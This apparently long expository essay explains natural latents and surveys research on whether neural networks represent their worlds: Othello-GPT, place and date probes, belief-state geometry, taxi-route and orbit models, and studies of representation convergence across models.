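Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* translates their argument into standard information theory. In those terms, the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is the sum of the part that learning X₁ would remove and the part that would remain. The part that would remain is at most ε_red, because X₁ alone determines Λ′ to within ε_red. The part that X₁ would remove is at most ε_med + ε_red, because X₁ provides at most ε_med of information about X₂ beyond what Λ provides, and X₂ also determines Λ′ to within ε_red.

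A natural latent is redundant, so every mediator determines it, which makes it the smallest mediator. It also mediates, so it determines every redundant variable, which makes it the largest redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other. Such latents, which Wentworth and Lorell call isomorphic, contain the same information, perhaps in different codes, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.

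Wentworth and Lorell use the first two consequences to suggest why different minds might converge on natural latents. A system with limited memory that has to predict one part of the world from another would tend to keep the smallest sufficient summary. A system that can't rely on any single input would tend to track what it can learn from several. The theorem doesn't prove these intuitions about learning. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* says that the argument from memory doesn't explain why people have a concept of dogs, because the properties dogs share include a genome of about 1.2 gigabytes, which nobody memorises.

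### Why nothing weaker will do

Half of Theorem 2 now follows immediately. If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's mediates between the same observables, then Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. Bob could be an alien or a neural network, since the proof uses only his predictions and the fact that his latent mediates.

Conversely, only natural latents provide this guarantee. Suppose Alice's latent mediates and is a function of every latent that Bob might have. Bob's latent only has to mediate, and X₁ itself does that, because nothing about X₁ remains uncertain once its value is given. Bob might therefore use the raw data X₁ as his latent, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. By the same argument, it must also be a function of X₂. Alice's latent therefore satisfies redundancy as well as mediation, which makes it natural.

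Readers of the forum version of *Natural Latents* pointed out two parts of the statement that are easy to miss. It has to assume that Alice's latent mediates, because otherwise a constant, such as a variable that always equals 7, would pass as a function of anything Bob might use. The guarantee also has to cover every latent Bob might have. If Alice already knew that Bob thought exactly as she did, she could translate between them without a natural latent.

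The bounds allow for errors in mediation and redundancy, but the theorems assume that Alice and Bob agree exactly about the observables. In the same discussion, Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged that their results don't always hold when the agreement is only approximate. They mentioned that a version based on the lengths of computer programs still holds in that case.

### Two thousand coin flips

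Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a biased coin. Carol considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first median is approximately redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same median.

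The second batch leaves real doubt about the first median only if the bias is close to one half. With 1,000 flips, Carol can estimate the bias to within roughly 1/√1000 ≈ 0.03 either way, so the doubtful region covers about 6% of the possible biases. There, she has about 1 bit of uncertainty about the median. This suggests an average of 0.06 bits, and the full calculation gives 0.058. Theorem 1 then guarantees that the bias determines the median to within

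0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

out of the 1 bit that the median contains. The first batch fixes its own median exactly, so only one of the two redundancy errors really counts, and a more careful bound is 0.058 bits. The true figure is about 0.04.

Neither the median nor the exact bias is a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one of them, so it doesn't mediate between the batches. For example, if the first batch contains 900 heads, the second probably contains about 900 too, but someone who knows only that heads was in the majority can't predict this. The exact bias mediates perfectly, but it has infinitely many decimal places, and 1,000 flips determine only the first one or two. Each further digit adds about 3.3 bits of uncertainty, so H(Λ | X₁) grows without limit.

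The bias therefore has to be rounded before it can meet the entropy condition. Suppose Alice divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and records only which one contains the bias. The approximate errors for two batches of 1,000 flips are:

| Number of intervals | Information in the latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 bit | 2.9 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 10 | 3.3 bits | 1.0 bit | 0.3 bits |
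| 100 | 6.6 bits | 0.01 bits | 2.3 bits |

Coarse rounding discards information that the batches share, and fine rounding keeps digits that can't be determined from either batch. *Daniel C's Shortform* describes the latent's entropy as the quantity that sets this trade-off. Larger batches don't remove the trade-off, but they make the errors smaller relative to the shared information. With 100,000 flips in each batch and 100 intervals, the errors are again about 1.0 and 0.3 bits, while the batches share about 7.2 bits. The guarantee is still informative at 1,000 flips. If Bob's latent mediates exactly, it leaves at most about 0.6 of the 3.3 bits in Alice's choice among ten intervals undetermined.

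Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work avoided rounding by using a weaker form of redundancy, which requires only that X₁ add almost no information about Λ once X₂ is known, and vice versa. The exact bias meets this condition with an error of about half a bit. But the condition gives weaker guarantees, because the latents may contain random noise that no other agent shares.

Using the exact frequency of heads over all the flips would create a dependence between the batches instead of removing one. If Alice knows that there were 1,203 heads altogether and sees 598 in the first batch, she knows that there were 605 in the second. This happens because the last digits of the frequency describe the particular flips, while only the first digits describe the coin. *Natural Latents: The Math* gives a similar warning using a die.

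Some observables have no natural latent. With only three flips of the coin, a redundant variable would have to be readable from any single flip, which can reveal at most heads or tails. But the other flips may come out differently, and knowing one flip doesn't make the others independent of each other. Alice has to group many flips into each observable before the bias is even approximately a natural latent.

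### Temperature

The standard physical example is a gas at equilibrium in a sealed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the positions and velocities of the atoms in two separate chunks of the gas. Temperature is approximately redundant, because it can be estimated from either chunk alone. In a chunk of argon with 10¹⁸ atoms (a few hundredths of a cubic centimetre at room conditions), the atoms' energies determine the temperature to within about a quarter of a millionth of a degree. Temperature also approximately mediates between the chunks, because collisions scramble every other detail on the way from one to the other.

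By Theorem 1, temperature determines anything else that both chunks reveal, such as whether the gas is above 50 °C. Any variable that accounts for the correlation between the chunks must contain the temperature, even one that records the movement of every atom in the gas between them.

The natural latent depends on the choice of observables, so a claim that a variable is natural must specify which parts of the world it is natural over. If gas can flow in and out of the container, and someone can compress it, a chunk of the gas reveals its pressure and the number of molecules per unit volume as well as its temperature. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* takes all three quantities together as the natural latent, although the ideal gas law lets any one be computed from the other two. If two pistons of gas push against each other, they settle at the same pressure but may keep different temperatures,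 so only the pressure is natural across the pair. Two pistons that exchange heat share a temperature instead. When the gas freezes, temperature and pressure no longer suffice, because every piece of the solid also reveals the position and orientation of the whole.

### The die and the network

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies the theory to the example in which Alice explains a series of numbers by the bias of a die and Bob by a big neural network. Take the first hundred numbers as X₁ and the next hundred as X₂. The bias is approximately natural over them in Alice's model. A researcher who studies the network's activations could then draw one of three conclusions:

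| What the researcher establishes about some activations | What follows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| They mediate between the two sets of numbers | The activations determine the bias | They may contain other information too |
| Either set of numbers is enough to estimate them | The bias determines the activations | They may contain only part of the bias, such as how often a 1 or a 2 comes up |
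| Both | Each determines the other | Only the code in which the network stores the information |

Suppose the network stores how many times each face came up in the first hundred rolls. These six counts mediate, because given the counts, the order of the rolls doesn't help predict the next hundred. A researcher could therefore estimate the bias from them. But the counts aren't redundant, because they include details that can't be determined from the second hundred rolls, such as whether the first hundred had 18 sixes or 19. A coarser variable that kept only what can be learned from each set of rolls alone would come closer to Alice's "bias of the die".

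Mediation alone can be a trivial finding. If the network's predictions about the next hundred numbers depend on the first hundred only through its activations, the full set of activations mediates automatically, just as the raw data did when Bob used X₁ as his latent. A researcher learns much more by finding a few directions that mediate. The isomorphism also doesn't guarantee that a linear probe could read the bias, which might be a complicated function of the activations.

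When both conditions hold, they provide a standard for whether a label is correct, which the methods based on examples lacked. "Bias of the die" is correct because the activations and Alice's latent contain the same information about named observables, whatever words a person or language model would have chosen. However, Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two agents already share X₁ and X₂ and divide them up in the same way. So the theory extends agreement about observables to agreement about latents, much as causal abstraction extended content from inputs and outputs to intermediate states. It doesn't explain what gives the observables their meaning.

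### Nouns as clusters

A die has an obvious latent, but most words don't come with a statistical model, so *Natural Latents: The Concepts* starts from how people learn words. A one-megabyte image has about 8 million bits, so there are 2^(2^8,000,000) ways to sort all such images into dogs and non-dogs. Someone who started with no preference among them would need about 2^8,000,000 labelled examples to find the right one, but people usually need only one to five. They must therefore have noticed most of the structure before they heard the word, which leaves only a small set of candidates for its meaning. People who have met different dogs also agree about what "dog" means, which suggests that the candidates are things anyone can learn from different samples.

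The proposal is that a noun picks out a cluster of similar things. Each animal is a point in a space whose axes are properties such as its genome, fur, face and bark. Two natural latents then come into play:

- The cluster label, whether this animal is a dog, is natural over the animal's properties. Its genome, its face or its bark is enough to settle the question, and many of these properties become roughly independent once it is settled.
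- The cluster parameters, the general statistical properties of dogs, are natural over large random groups of dogs. A single dog won't do as an observable, because it might have three legs, but any group of several thousand reveals that dogs usually have four.

The parameters and the set of animals that count as dogs depend on each other, which looks circular, but clustering algorithms have the same circularity and still reach an answer. For example, an algorithm might be given five animals that weigh 2, 4, 6, 20 and 24 kilograms, and start by guessing that there are two clusters centred on 2 and 4. The first animal is closer to 2 and the rest are closer to 4, so the centres move to the averages of the two groups, 2 and 13.5. The first three animals are now closer to 2, so the averages become 4 and 22. Another round changes nothing. Different starting guesses can lead to different stable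 answers, but there are usually only a few.

One reader objected that this only moves the circularity to the choice of axes. Someone who knows to compare genomes, fur and barks already knows what dogs are like, and there are nearly infinitely many other axes. The response was that choosing axes is a separate problem, which the method handles by looking for clusters that stay the same under many different choices. This is plausible for dogs, which differ from other animals in so many ways that almost any broad selection of biological properties would separate them. The reader's objection still has some force, because the clusters are stable across axes that somebody had already thought relevant.

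The proposal is also meant to cover things people invent, such as laws. Laws are redundant over the police officers and courts that enforce them, so an alien who studied enough of them could learn the same laws. People could change the laws only by changing what many others do, and the alien couldn't change them by redescribing the data. The companion post does not argue that laws also satisfy mediation, which for something so abstract would usually require conditioning on many lower-level variables first. Even a wooden chair needs two latents, one for its shape, which is natural over different times, and one for its position and orientation at a given moment, which is natural over its parts.

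Wentworth and Lorell therefore call the conditions a low-level tool, from which they hope to build structures rich enough to capture what ordinary words mean. A label such as "deception" would need such a structure, and knowing that a latent is natural might not be enough to identify it as deception. Another reader observed that if "good" is a natural abstraction, then so is "seems good but is actually bad". Someone who found a natural latent in a network would still have to specify observables on which the two differ to tell which one it was.

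## Tests in which the true state of the world is known

The label "deception" is hard to check because nobody can look up whether a chatbot was deceiving its user at a particular moment. Some researchers therefore study networks trained on small worlds in which every fact is known, such as a board game or a simulated solar system. Others test language models on facts that anyone can find in an atlas. Several of these networks represented their world accurately, but others did not, even though their predictions were almost perfect.

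### A board that the network never saw

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on games of Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each new disc must trap a line of opposing discs, which then change colour. The network received each game only as a list of squares, such as A4 or H6, with no rules and no picture of a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, the team chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it, and that copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

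The team then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than their error of about 27% on an untrained network. More flexible probes, with a hidden layer, got only 1.7% wrong on the trained network but about 26% wrong on the untrained one. The probes' flexibility therefore can't explain the low error by itself.

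To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe indicated a different disc on one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each missed legal move and each included illegal move as an error. Measured against the edited board, the network's original predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors, and the edit reduced this to 0.12. The errors also fell, from 2.59 to 0.06, on boards that no legal game could produce, where memorised games would not have helped the network.

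The failure of the linear probes had a simple cause. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A disc is black when m × t = 1. A linear probe for black would have to find numbers a, b and c such that

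a·m + b·t + c

is positive when (m, t) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and negative when it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The first two scores add up to 2c, and so do the last two, so c would have to be both positive and negative. The information about colour is all there, but no linear probe can get it from m and t.

Linear probes classified up to 99.6% of Othello squares correctly as "mine", "yours" or "empty", compared with 75% for "black", "white" or "empty". Adding a direction to the activations also changed a disc's owner in the network's representation, leaving an average of 0.10 errors. The colour labels were accurate, since a disc's colour follows from its owner and whose turn it is, but the network stored ownership, rather than colour, in a simple form. Researchers first probed for colour even though they had a complete description of the game.

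The board representation also doesn't account for everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than it had the full board. Editing this representation still changed the network's predictions late in the game, so it may use the board alongside a shortcut, such as checking which squares are empty.

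### Places and dates in a language model

Language models learn from text about the real world, and some facts about that world are easy to check. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of tens of thousands of places, historical figures, artworks and news stories through the Llama 2 models. They trained linear probes to predict, from the model's internal activations, the latitude and longitude of each place or the date associated with each person, artwork or news story. They tested the probes on names left out of the training and scored them by R², the fraction of variance explained. With the largest model, the probes scored 0.91 for places around the world, 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died and 0.36 for places in New York City, many of which are obscure. More flexible probes scored only slightly higher.

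A high score doesn't prove that the model represents latitude and longitude. The model might only have a direction for each country that indicates whether a town is in it. A probe could then give the France direction a weight of 46 and the Brazil direction a weight of −10, which would place every French town at 46° north and every Brazilian town at 10° south. The model would represent which country each town is in, but the latitudes would come from the coordinates the researchers used to train the probe.

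Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to a town's true location than it put the town itself, so random guessing would score 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the town's country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong absolute position. They took this as weak evidence that the model has its own map, which the probe must convert into human coordinates. They could not rule out that the model instead has a hierarchy of yes-or-no features for regions that cross borders.

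They also looked for signs that the models use these representations. One neuron in the smallest model tracked the release dates of artworks, and fixing its activity at different levels changed the decade that the model gave for a song, a film and a book. When they switched off another neuron, which tracked location, the ten predictions that worsened most were all about climate, such as the code for a tropical savanna. Since climate varies with latitude, "climate" might be a better label for that neuron than "location".

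### When a quantity lies along a curve

A probe for latitude or date assumes that the quantity increases along a straight line in activation space. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) does not make this assumption. It reuses Gurnee and Tegmark's data, including 29,503 songs, books and films, and finds curved representations of time and space in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

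A simulated car gives a clearer test of why the shape matters. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a network that predicts the next image of a car in a valley from the car's current state and a push to the left or right. The activations for different positions of the car lay along a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along this curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up and down the hill. Moving the activation in a straight line between two points on the curve garbled the image or made the car jump.

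For example, suppose the activations that represent the car's position lie on a half circle that runs from (1, 0) at one end of the valley, through (0, 1), to (−1, 0) at the other end. The midpoint of the straight line between the ends is (0, 0), which is a distance of 1 from every activation that represents a position, so there is no reason to expect the network to turn it into a sensible image. An experimenter who tried only straight-line steering might wrongly conclude that the activations didn't represent the car's position.

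Goodfire also argues that sparse autoencoders can break a curve into features whose labels don't show what the whole curve represents. One curve in a language model runs from perfect rhymes for "-ore", such as "door", to poor ones, such as "wire". The 23 autoencoder features that reconstruct this curve have labels such as "words beginning with 'Hor'", and none of the labels mentions rhyme.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

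In Othello, the list of moves determines the board. More often, the evidence leaves several possibilities open, and a good predictor has to track how likely each one is. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, worked out in advance what a record of these probabilities should look like, then searched for it in a trained network.

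They generated their data from hidden Markov processes. Such a process has a few states that the observer can't see. At each step it outputs a symbol and moves to a new state, or stays where it is, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. In their main example there are three states and the symbols A, B and C. The probabilities of outputting an A and ending up in each state are:

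| Current state | A, then state 1 | A, then state 2 | A, then state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

An observer who starts with no idea of the state gives each a probability of 1/3. To update after seeing an A, the observer adds up each column and multiplies by 1/3, which gives 0.283, 0.025 and 0.025. These add up to 0.333, the probability of seeing an A at all. Dividing by this total gives the new belief:

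(0.85, 0.075, 0.075)

If a B comes next, the same calculation with the probabilities for B gives about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). If the B had come before the A, the result would have been (0.59, 0.36, 0.05), so the order of the symbols matters as well as how many of each there are.

The three probabilities add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. Plotting the beliefs for every possible sequence of symbols produces a fractal. The researchers trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol and fitted a linear map from its 64-entry activations to the three probabilities. The mapped activations formed a close copy of the fractal, and the copy was still good when the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they paired activations with the wrong beliefs, all the points collapsed to the centre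 of the triangle, so the fitting procedure could not have produced the fractal on its own.

The team used a second process to test whether the network represents more than its next prediction. The process outputs two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows where a group of three begins cannot use the first bit to predict the second, but needs it to predict the third. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-symbol predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The team could not read the beliefs from any single layer, only from the combined activations of all the layers.

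These are among the most precise predictions confirmed about a network's internals, but the processes had only three to five hidden states. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the represented beliefs to perform Bayesian updates. They also point out that infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same symbols. Their theory predicts that a network will represent beliefs about the states of a minimal such process, which may not be the one that produced the data.

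Simplex, the research organisation where Shai works, has continued this line of work. According to Shallow Review's catalogue of recent research, *Representation structure and geometry*, Simplex researchers have used constrained belief updates to explain geometric structures in transformers. They have also argued that training on next-token prediction implies in-context learning, the ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

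### Good directions from an impossible map

Legal moves are weak evidence that a network represents the state of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns of 1,000 spaces and continues until the board is full. A program that always picks a column at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

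In their main experiment, the researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between real taxi pick-up and drop-off points in Manhattan, without showing them a map. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes calculated with randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. To test for a coherent map, the researchers used pairs of routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. Any directions possible after one route are possible after the other, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both.

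| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Accepts the same continuations | Reaches the destination when half its turns are replaced at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 97% |

The test of continuations is strict, because a single difference counts as a failure. But the detours show that failing it has practical effects. The first network completed 99% of its journeys without detours and only 69% when each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by another legal one. When the researchers tried to draw the map implied by the third network's directions, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. Adding random errors to correct directions at the same rate produced a map much closer to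 Manhattan, so occasional random errors could not explain the result.

A probe identified the current intersection correctly more than 90% of the time in all three networks. An interpretability researcher might reasonably have labelled those activations "current location", and the label would have accurately described what they contained. But it would have been wrong to infer from the label that the network had a usable street map.

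Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests to Othello. The network trained on random games did well, but the one trained on championship games treated most pairs of move sequences that led to the same board as if they led to different boards. Earlier tests had shown little difference between the two networks. The evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board is therefore strongest for the version trained on random games.

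### Orbits without gravity

Newton's law of gravity is another known fact to test against. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. The team then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which should be easy for a network that already represents masses and distances, but its force predictions were poor. When the team searched for a formula that fitted these predictions, they got formulas that made no physical sense, with terms such as the cosine of a cosine, and a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. When they used a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they found Newton's law every time.

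The absence of force alone would not have been surprising, because Johannes Kepler predicted orbits very well from ellipses before Newton had explained them. But the team also trained the network on 100 small tasks whose answers depended directly on the planets' true state. The network often gave different answers for orbits in nearly the same state and similar answers for orbits in very different ones. This test measures what a network learns easily from new data, so it could miss information that is present in the activations but hard to reuse.

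The same method suggests one reason Othello networks can play legal moves even when they get part of the board wrong. When the researchers trained such networks to output the whole board, the networks often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board were frequently the same as on the right one. The networks seemed to recover enough of the board to work out the next move.

In a follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to how the network received its data. The original team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so the symbols for neighbouring positions started out unrelated. Even after training, the best linear probes recovered the positions behind these symbols with an R² of only about 0.86. Without accurate positions, it is hard to compute a force that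 depends on distance.

Liu and colleagues instead gave the network continuous coordinates, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. With a long history of past positions, the network fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, but with only the most recent positions, it developed representations of force. Someone with a long history can predict the next position by continuing the ellipse, while someone who knows only the last two positions needs the force. For example, suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, in units where gravity at that distance accelerates it by 1, and someone records its position every 0.2 units of time. It was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). If it kept going in a straight line, it would next be at (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it towards the sun by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, which gives (0.980, 0.199), the correct position to three decimal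 places.

A network can therefore make the same predictions by representing either an ellipse or a force, and in these experiments the length of the history determined which one it represented.

### Worlds whose states nobody can list

In all these experiments, the researchers had a list of the things a network could represent, such as 64 squares, 4,580 intersections or three hidden states, so they could compare a proposed label with the truth. Nobody has such a list for a coding assistant that might be misleading its user. The list would have to include facts about the program, the user and the assistant's own aims, and some of the important variables might have no familiar name. The Othello-GPT experiments show that training on prediction alone can produce a variable with a definite meaning that the network uses, but not that researchers could recognise such a variable without knowing the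 rules of the game.

The successes may also depend on unusual training data. Networks trained on random games and random walks were more coherent than those trained on championship games and shortest routes, probably because random data covers many situations that purposeful players and drivers avoid. Most text that people write is also purposeful, so the successes may not carry over directly to large language models. But these models learn from far more varied data than a list of taxi routes, so the failures may not carry over directly either.

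The test with equivalent routes may be easier to extend than the probes, because it needs only pairs of situations that are the same in the relevant respect, not a complete list of states. For example, a coding assistant might learn that its tests failed either from a log or from a colleague's message. If an activation means "the tests failed", it should affect the assistant's later reports the same way in both cases. Somebody still has to judge which situations are equivalent, and Vafa and colleagues leave worlds with unknown rules to future work.

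Shai and colleagues started with known hidden states and predicted a geometry. Wentworth has proposed working in the opposite direction, starting with a network trained on real-world data and looking for sets of activations that contain smaller copies of themselves. In the three-state example, seeing an A moves every possible belief into a smaller triangle nearer the corner for state 1, and B and C do the same for the other two corners. Repeating these moves produces the fractal. Someone who found the fractal first could try to work out the moves from it, and so learn how the network updates its beliefs from new input. Wentworth hopes this would reveal how the network's latent variables relate to its inputs, and from there which structures in the world they represent.

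One doubt about the proposal is that a large model may not have room for complete beliefs. Storing a probability for every combination of 100 variables with ten possible values each would take 10¹⁰⁰ numbers. A participant in the discussion suggested that a model might save space by keeping only the most likely value and a measure of spread, in which case the predicted geometry would not appear. Wentworth guessed that models exploit independence between variables. If all 100 variables were independent, the model could store ten probabilities for each, which would take 8,000 bits at 8 bits per probability, compared with about 330 bits for only the best guesses. Complete beliefs would then fit, but real variables are rarely all independent, and Wentworth saw it as a big open question how a network would lay out variables that are independent only once others are known. Shai and colleagues also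 expect that a model of language or a realistic board game would have to compress its beliefs, and they don't know what it would discard.

Even a clear fractal would fit any three hidden states that behaved in the same way, just as the seven points on a circle could stand for days of the week or seats at a table. Researchers would still have to find out which events in the world accompany each state.

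## Whether networks and people share the same concepts

Researchers describe a chatbot's internal states with existing words, such as "deception" or "tree". Such a word can be an accurate label only if the network divides up the world roughly as people do. The natural abstraction hypothesis implies that networks often will. Most of the evidence comes from comparing networks with each other. Far fewer studies compare networks with people, although the labels depend on agreement between the two.

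### Comparing two networks

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained for different purposes on different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Pictures and sentences are like the shadows, and the world that produces both is outside the cave.

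Huh and colleagues compare two networks by which inputs each treats as similar, because an entry in one network's activations has no counterpart in the other's. For each network, they take the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs and call this table of similarities the network's kernel. They then list each input's k nearest neighbours in each network and calculate the fraction that the two lists share.

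Suppose a vision model sees four photographs, a language model reads their captions, and k is 1:

| Subject | Activation in the vision model | Nearest neighbour | Activation in the language model | Nearest neighbour | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | (1, 0) | wolf (0.8) | (0, 1) | wolf (0.8) | yes |
| Wolf | (0.8, 0.6) | dog (0.96) | (−0.6, 0.8) | fox (0.8) | no |
| Dog | (0.6, 0.8) | wolf (0.96) | (−1, 0) | sledge (0.8) | no |
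| Sledge | (0, 1) | dog (0.8) | (−0.8, −0.6) | dog (0.8) | yes |

The score is 2/4, or 0.5. Two unrelated models would average 1/3, because each subject has three possible neighbours. No subject has the same activation in both models, but this doesn't by itself lower the score, because rotating all of a model's activations together leaves its dot products unchanged.

Huh and colleagues ran this test on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions, using ten neighbours for each. Better language models tended to agree more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, meaning that the two models shared, on average, between one and two neighbours out of ten. The researchers leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks were more similar to one another.

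They suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to favour simple solutions. They also prove that it happens in an idealised world. Some networks learn by working out which observations occur close together. Under mild conditions, the best such network gives observations a and b the similarity

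log( P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) )

plus a constant. For example, if wolves and snow each appear in 10% of scenes, they would appear together in 1% by chance. If they actually appear together in 5%, their similarity is log 5, or about 1.6. Now suppose that every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and that no two events share either. Pictures then occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences do, so a vision model and a language model learn the same similarities.

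Real pictures and sentences don't match up one to one. Many photographs fit the caption "a wolf in snow", and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture could easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

### What remains after correction

Unrelated networks can also look alike. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two ways that network size inflates similarity scores. Many measures of overall similarity rise with the number of entries in the activations, even if those entries are random. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 32 layers each give 1,024 comparisons, so the highest score may be high by chance.

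To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the right pictures. They then repeat the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. Let τ be the score that only about 5% of these shuffled runs exceed. A measured score s becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. If s is 0.40 and τ is 0.25, for instance, the corrected score is 0.20.

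Much of the apparent convergence then disappeared. With linear CKA, a common measure of overall similarity, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one, because networks that matched in every respect would also share neighbours.

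But in a set of only 1,024 pictures, a picture's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for neighbours among up to 15 million pictures and captions. The agreement score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a larger collection, a vision model can match a photograph of a car with one of another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one for another car of the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement, so the size of the collection doesn't explain the fall.

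When Koepke and colleagues kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable as the collection grew. They infer that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so by their reasoning the agreement that survived Gröger's correction also reflects broad categories. More detailed captions increased agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words. When they measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent language models no longer followed the trend that Huh and colleagues had found.

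These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers use different standards of agreement. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the Platonic hypothesis claims agreement by the strictest standard, but its evidence comes from shared neighbours, a standard close to the weakest. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that more capable networks tend to agree, but less so as the standard becomes stricter.

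Even close agreement would not settle what the representations mean. Landau and Keren argue that these methods face the disjunction problem because they measure correlation. For example, two lie detectors could agree perfectly because both respond to obedience.

### Translating without a dictionary

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tried something harder than counting neighbours. They worked with embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers called an embedding. They gave one model a million passages and another model a different million, so that they had no passage in both forms. They then trained a translator to meet several conditions:

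- An embedding translated into the other model's space and back should end up where it started.
- A separate network should be unable to tell translated embeddings from genuine ones.
- Two passages that were similar before translation should be about as similar afterwards.

None of these conditions concerns what a passage is about. The method relies on the embeddings forming a distinctive pattern, much as someone could match two unlabelled maps of the same towns by comparing the distances between towns. It would fail if the pattern were too regular. If the seven days of the week lay evenly around a circle, Monday in one model could match any day in the other.

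To test a translated embedding, the team checked whether the closest of 8,192 genuine embeddings came from the right passage. It did 82% to 100% of the time, depending on which of 20 combinations of source and target model was tested. In six of these combinations, the embeddings matched almost perfectly even without translation, while in the other 14 they essentially never did.

The team trained the translators on search queries and Wikipedia answers. On tweets, most combinations still found the right match at least 87% of the time. On medical records, many did much worse. One fell from 84% to 1% and another from 95% to 8%, though some still scored 100%. Training was also unstable, so the team ran it several times and kept the best result.

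This is stronger evidence of shared structure than a neighbour score of 0.16, but the claim is narrower, because Jha and colleagues propose convergence only for networks with the same training objective and the same kind of data. Their method also doesn't supply meanings. It can convert an embedding of a private email into the space of a familiar model, where a researcher can find out that the email is about, say, a contract, but only because somebody already knows how to interpret that model.

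### The same picture drawn in two ways

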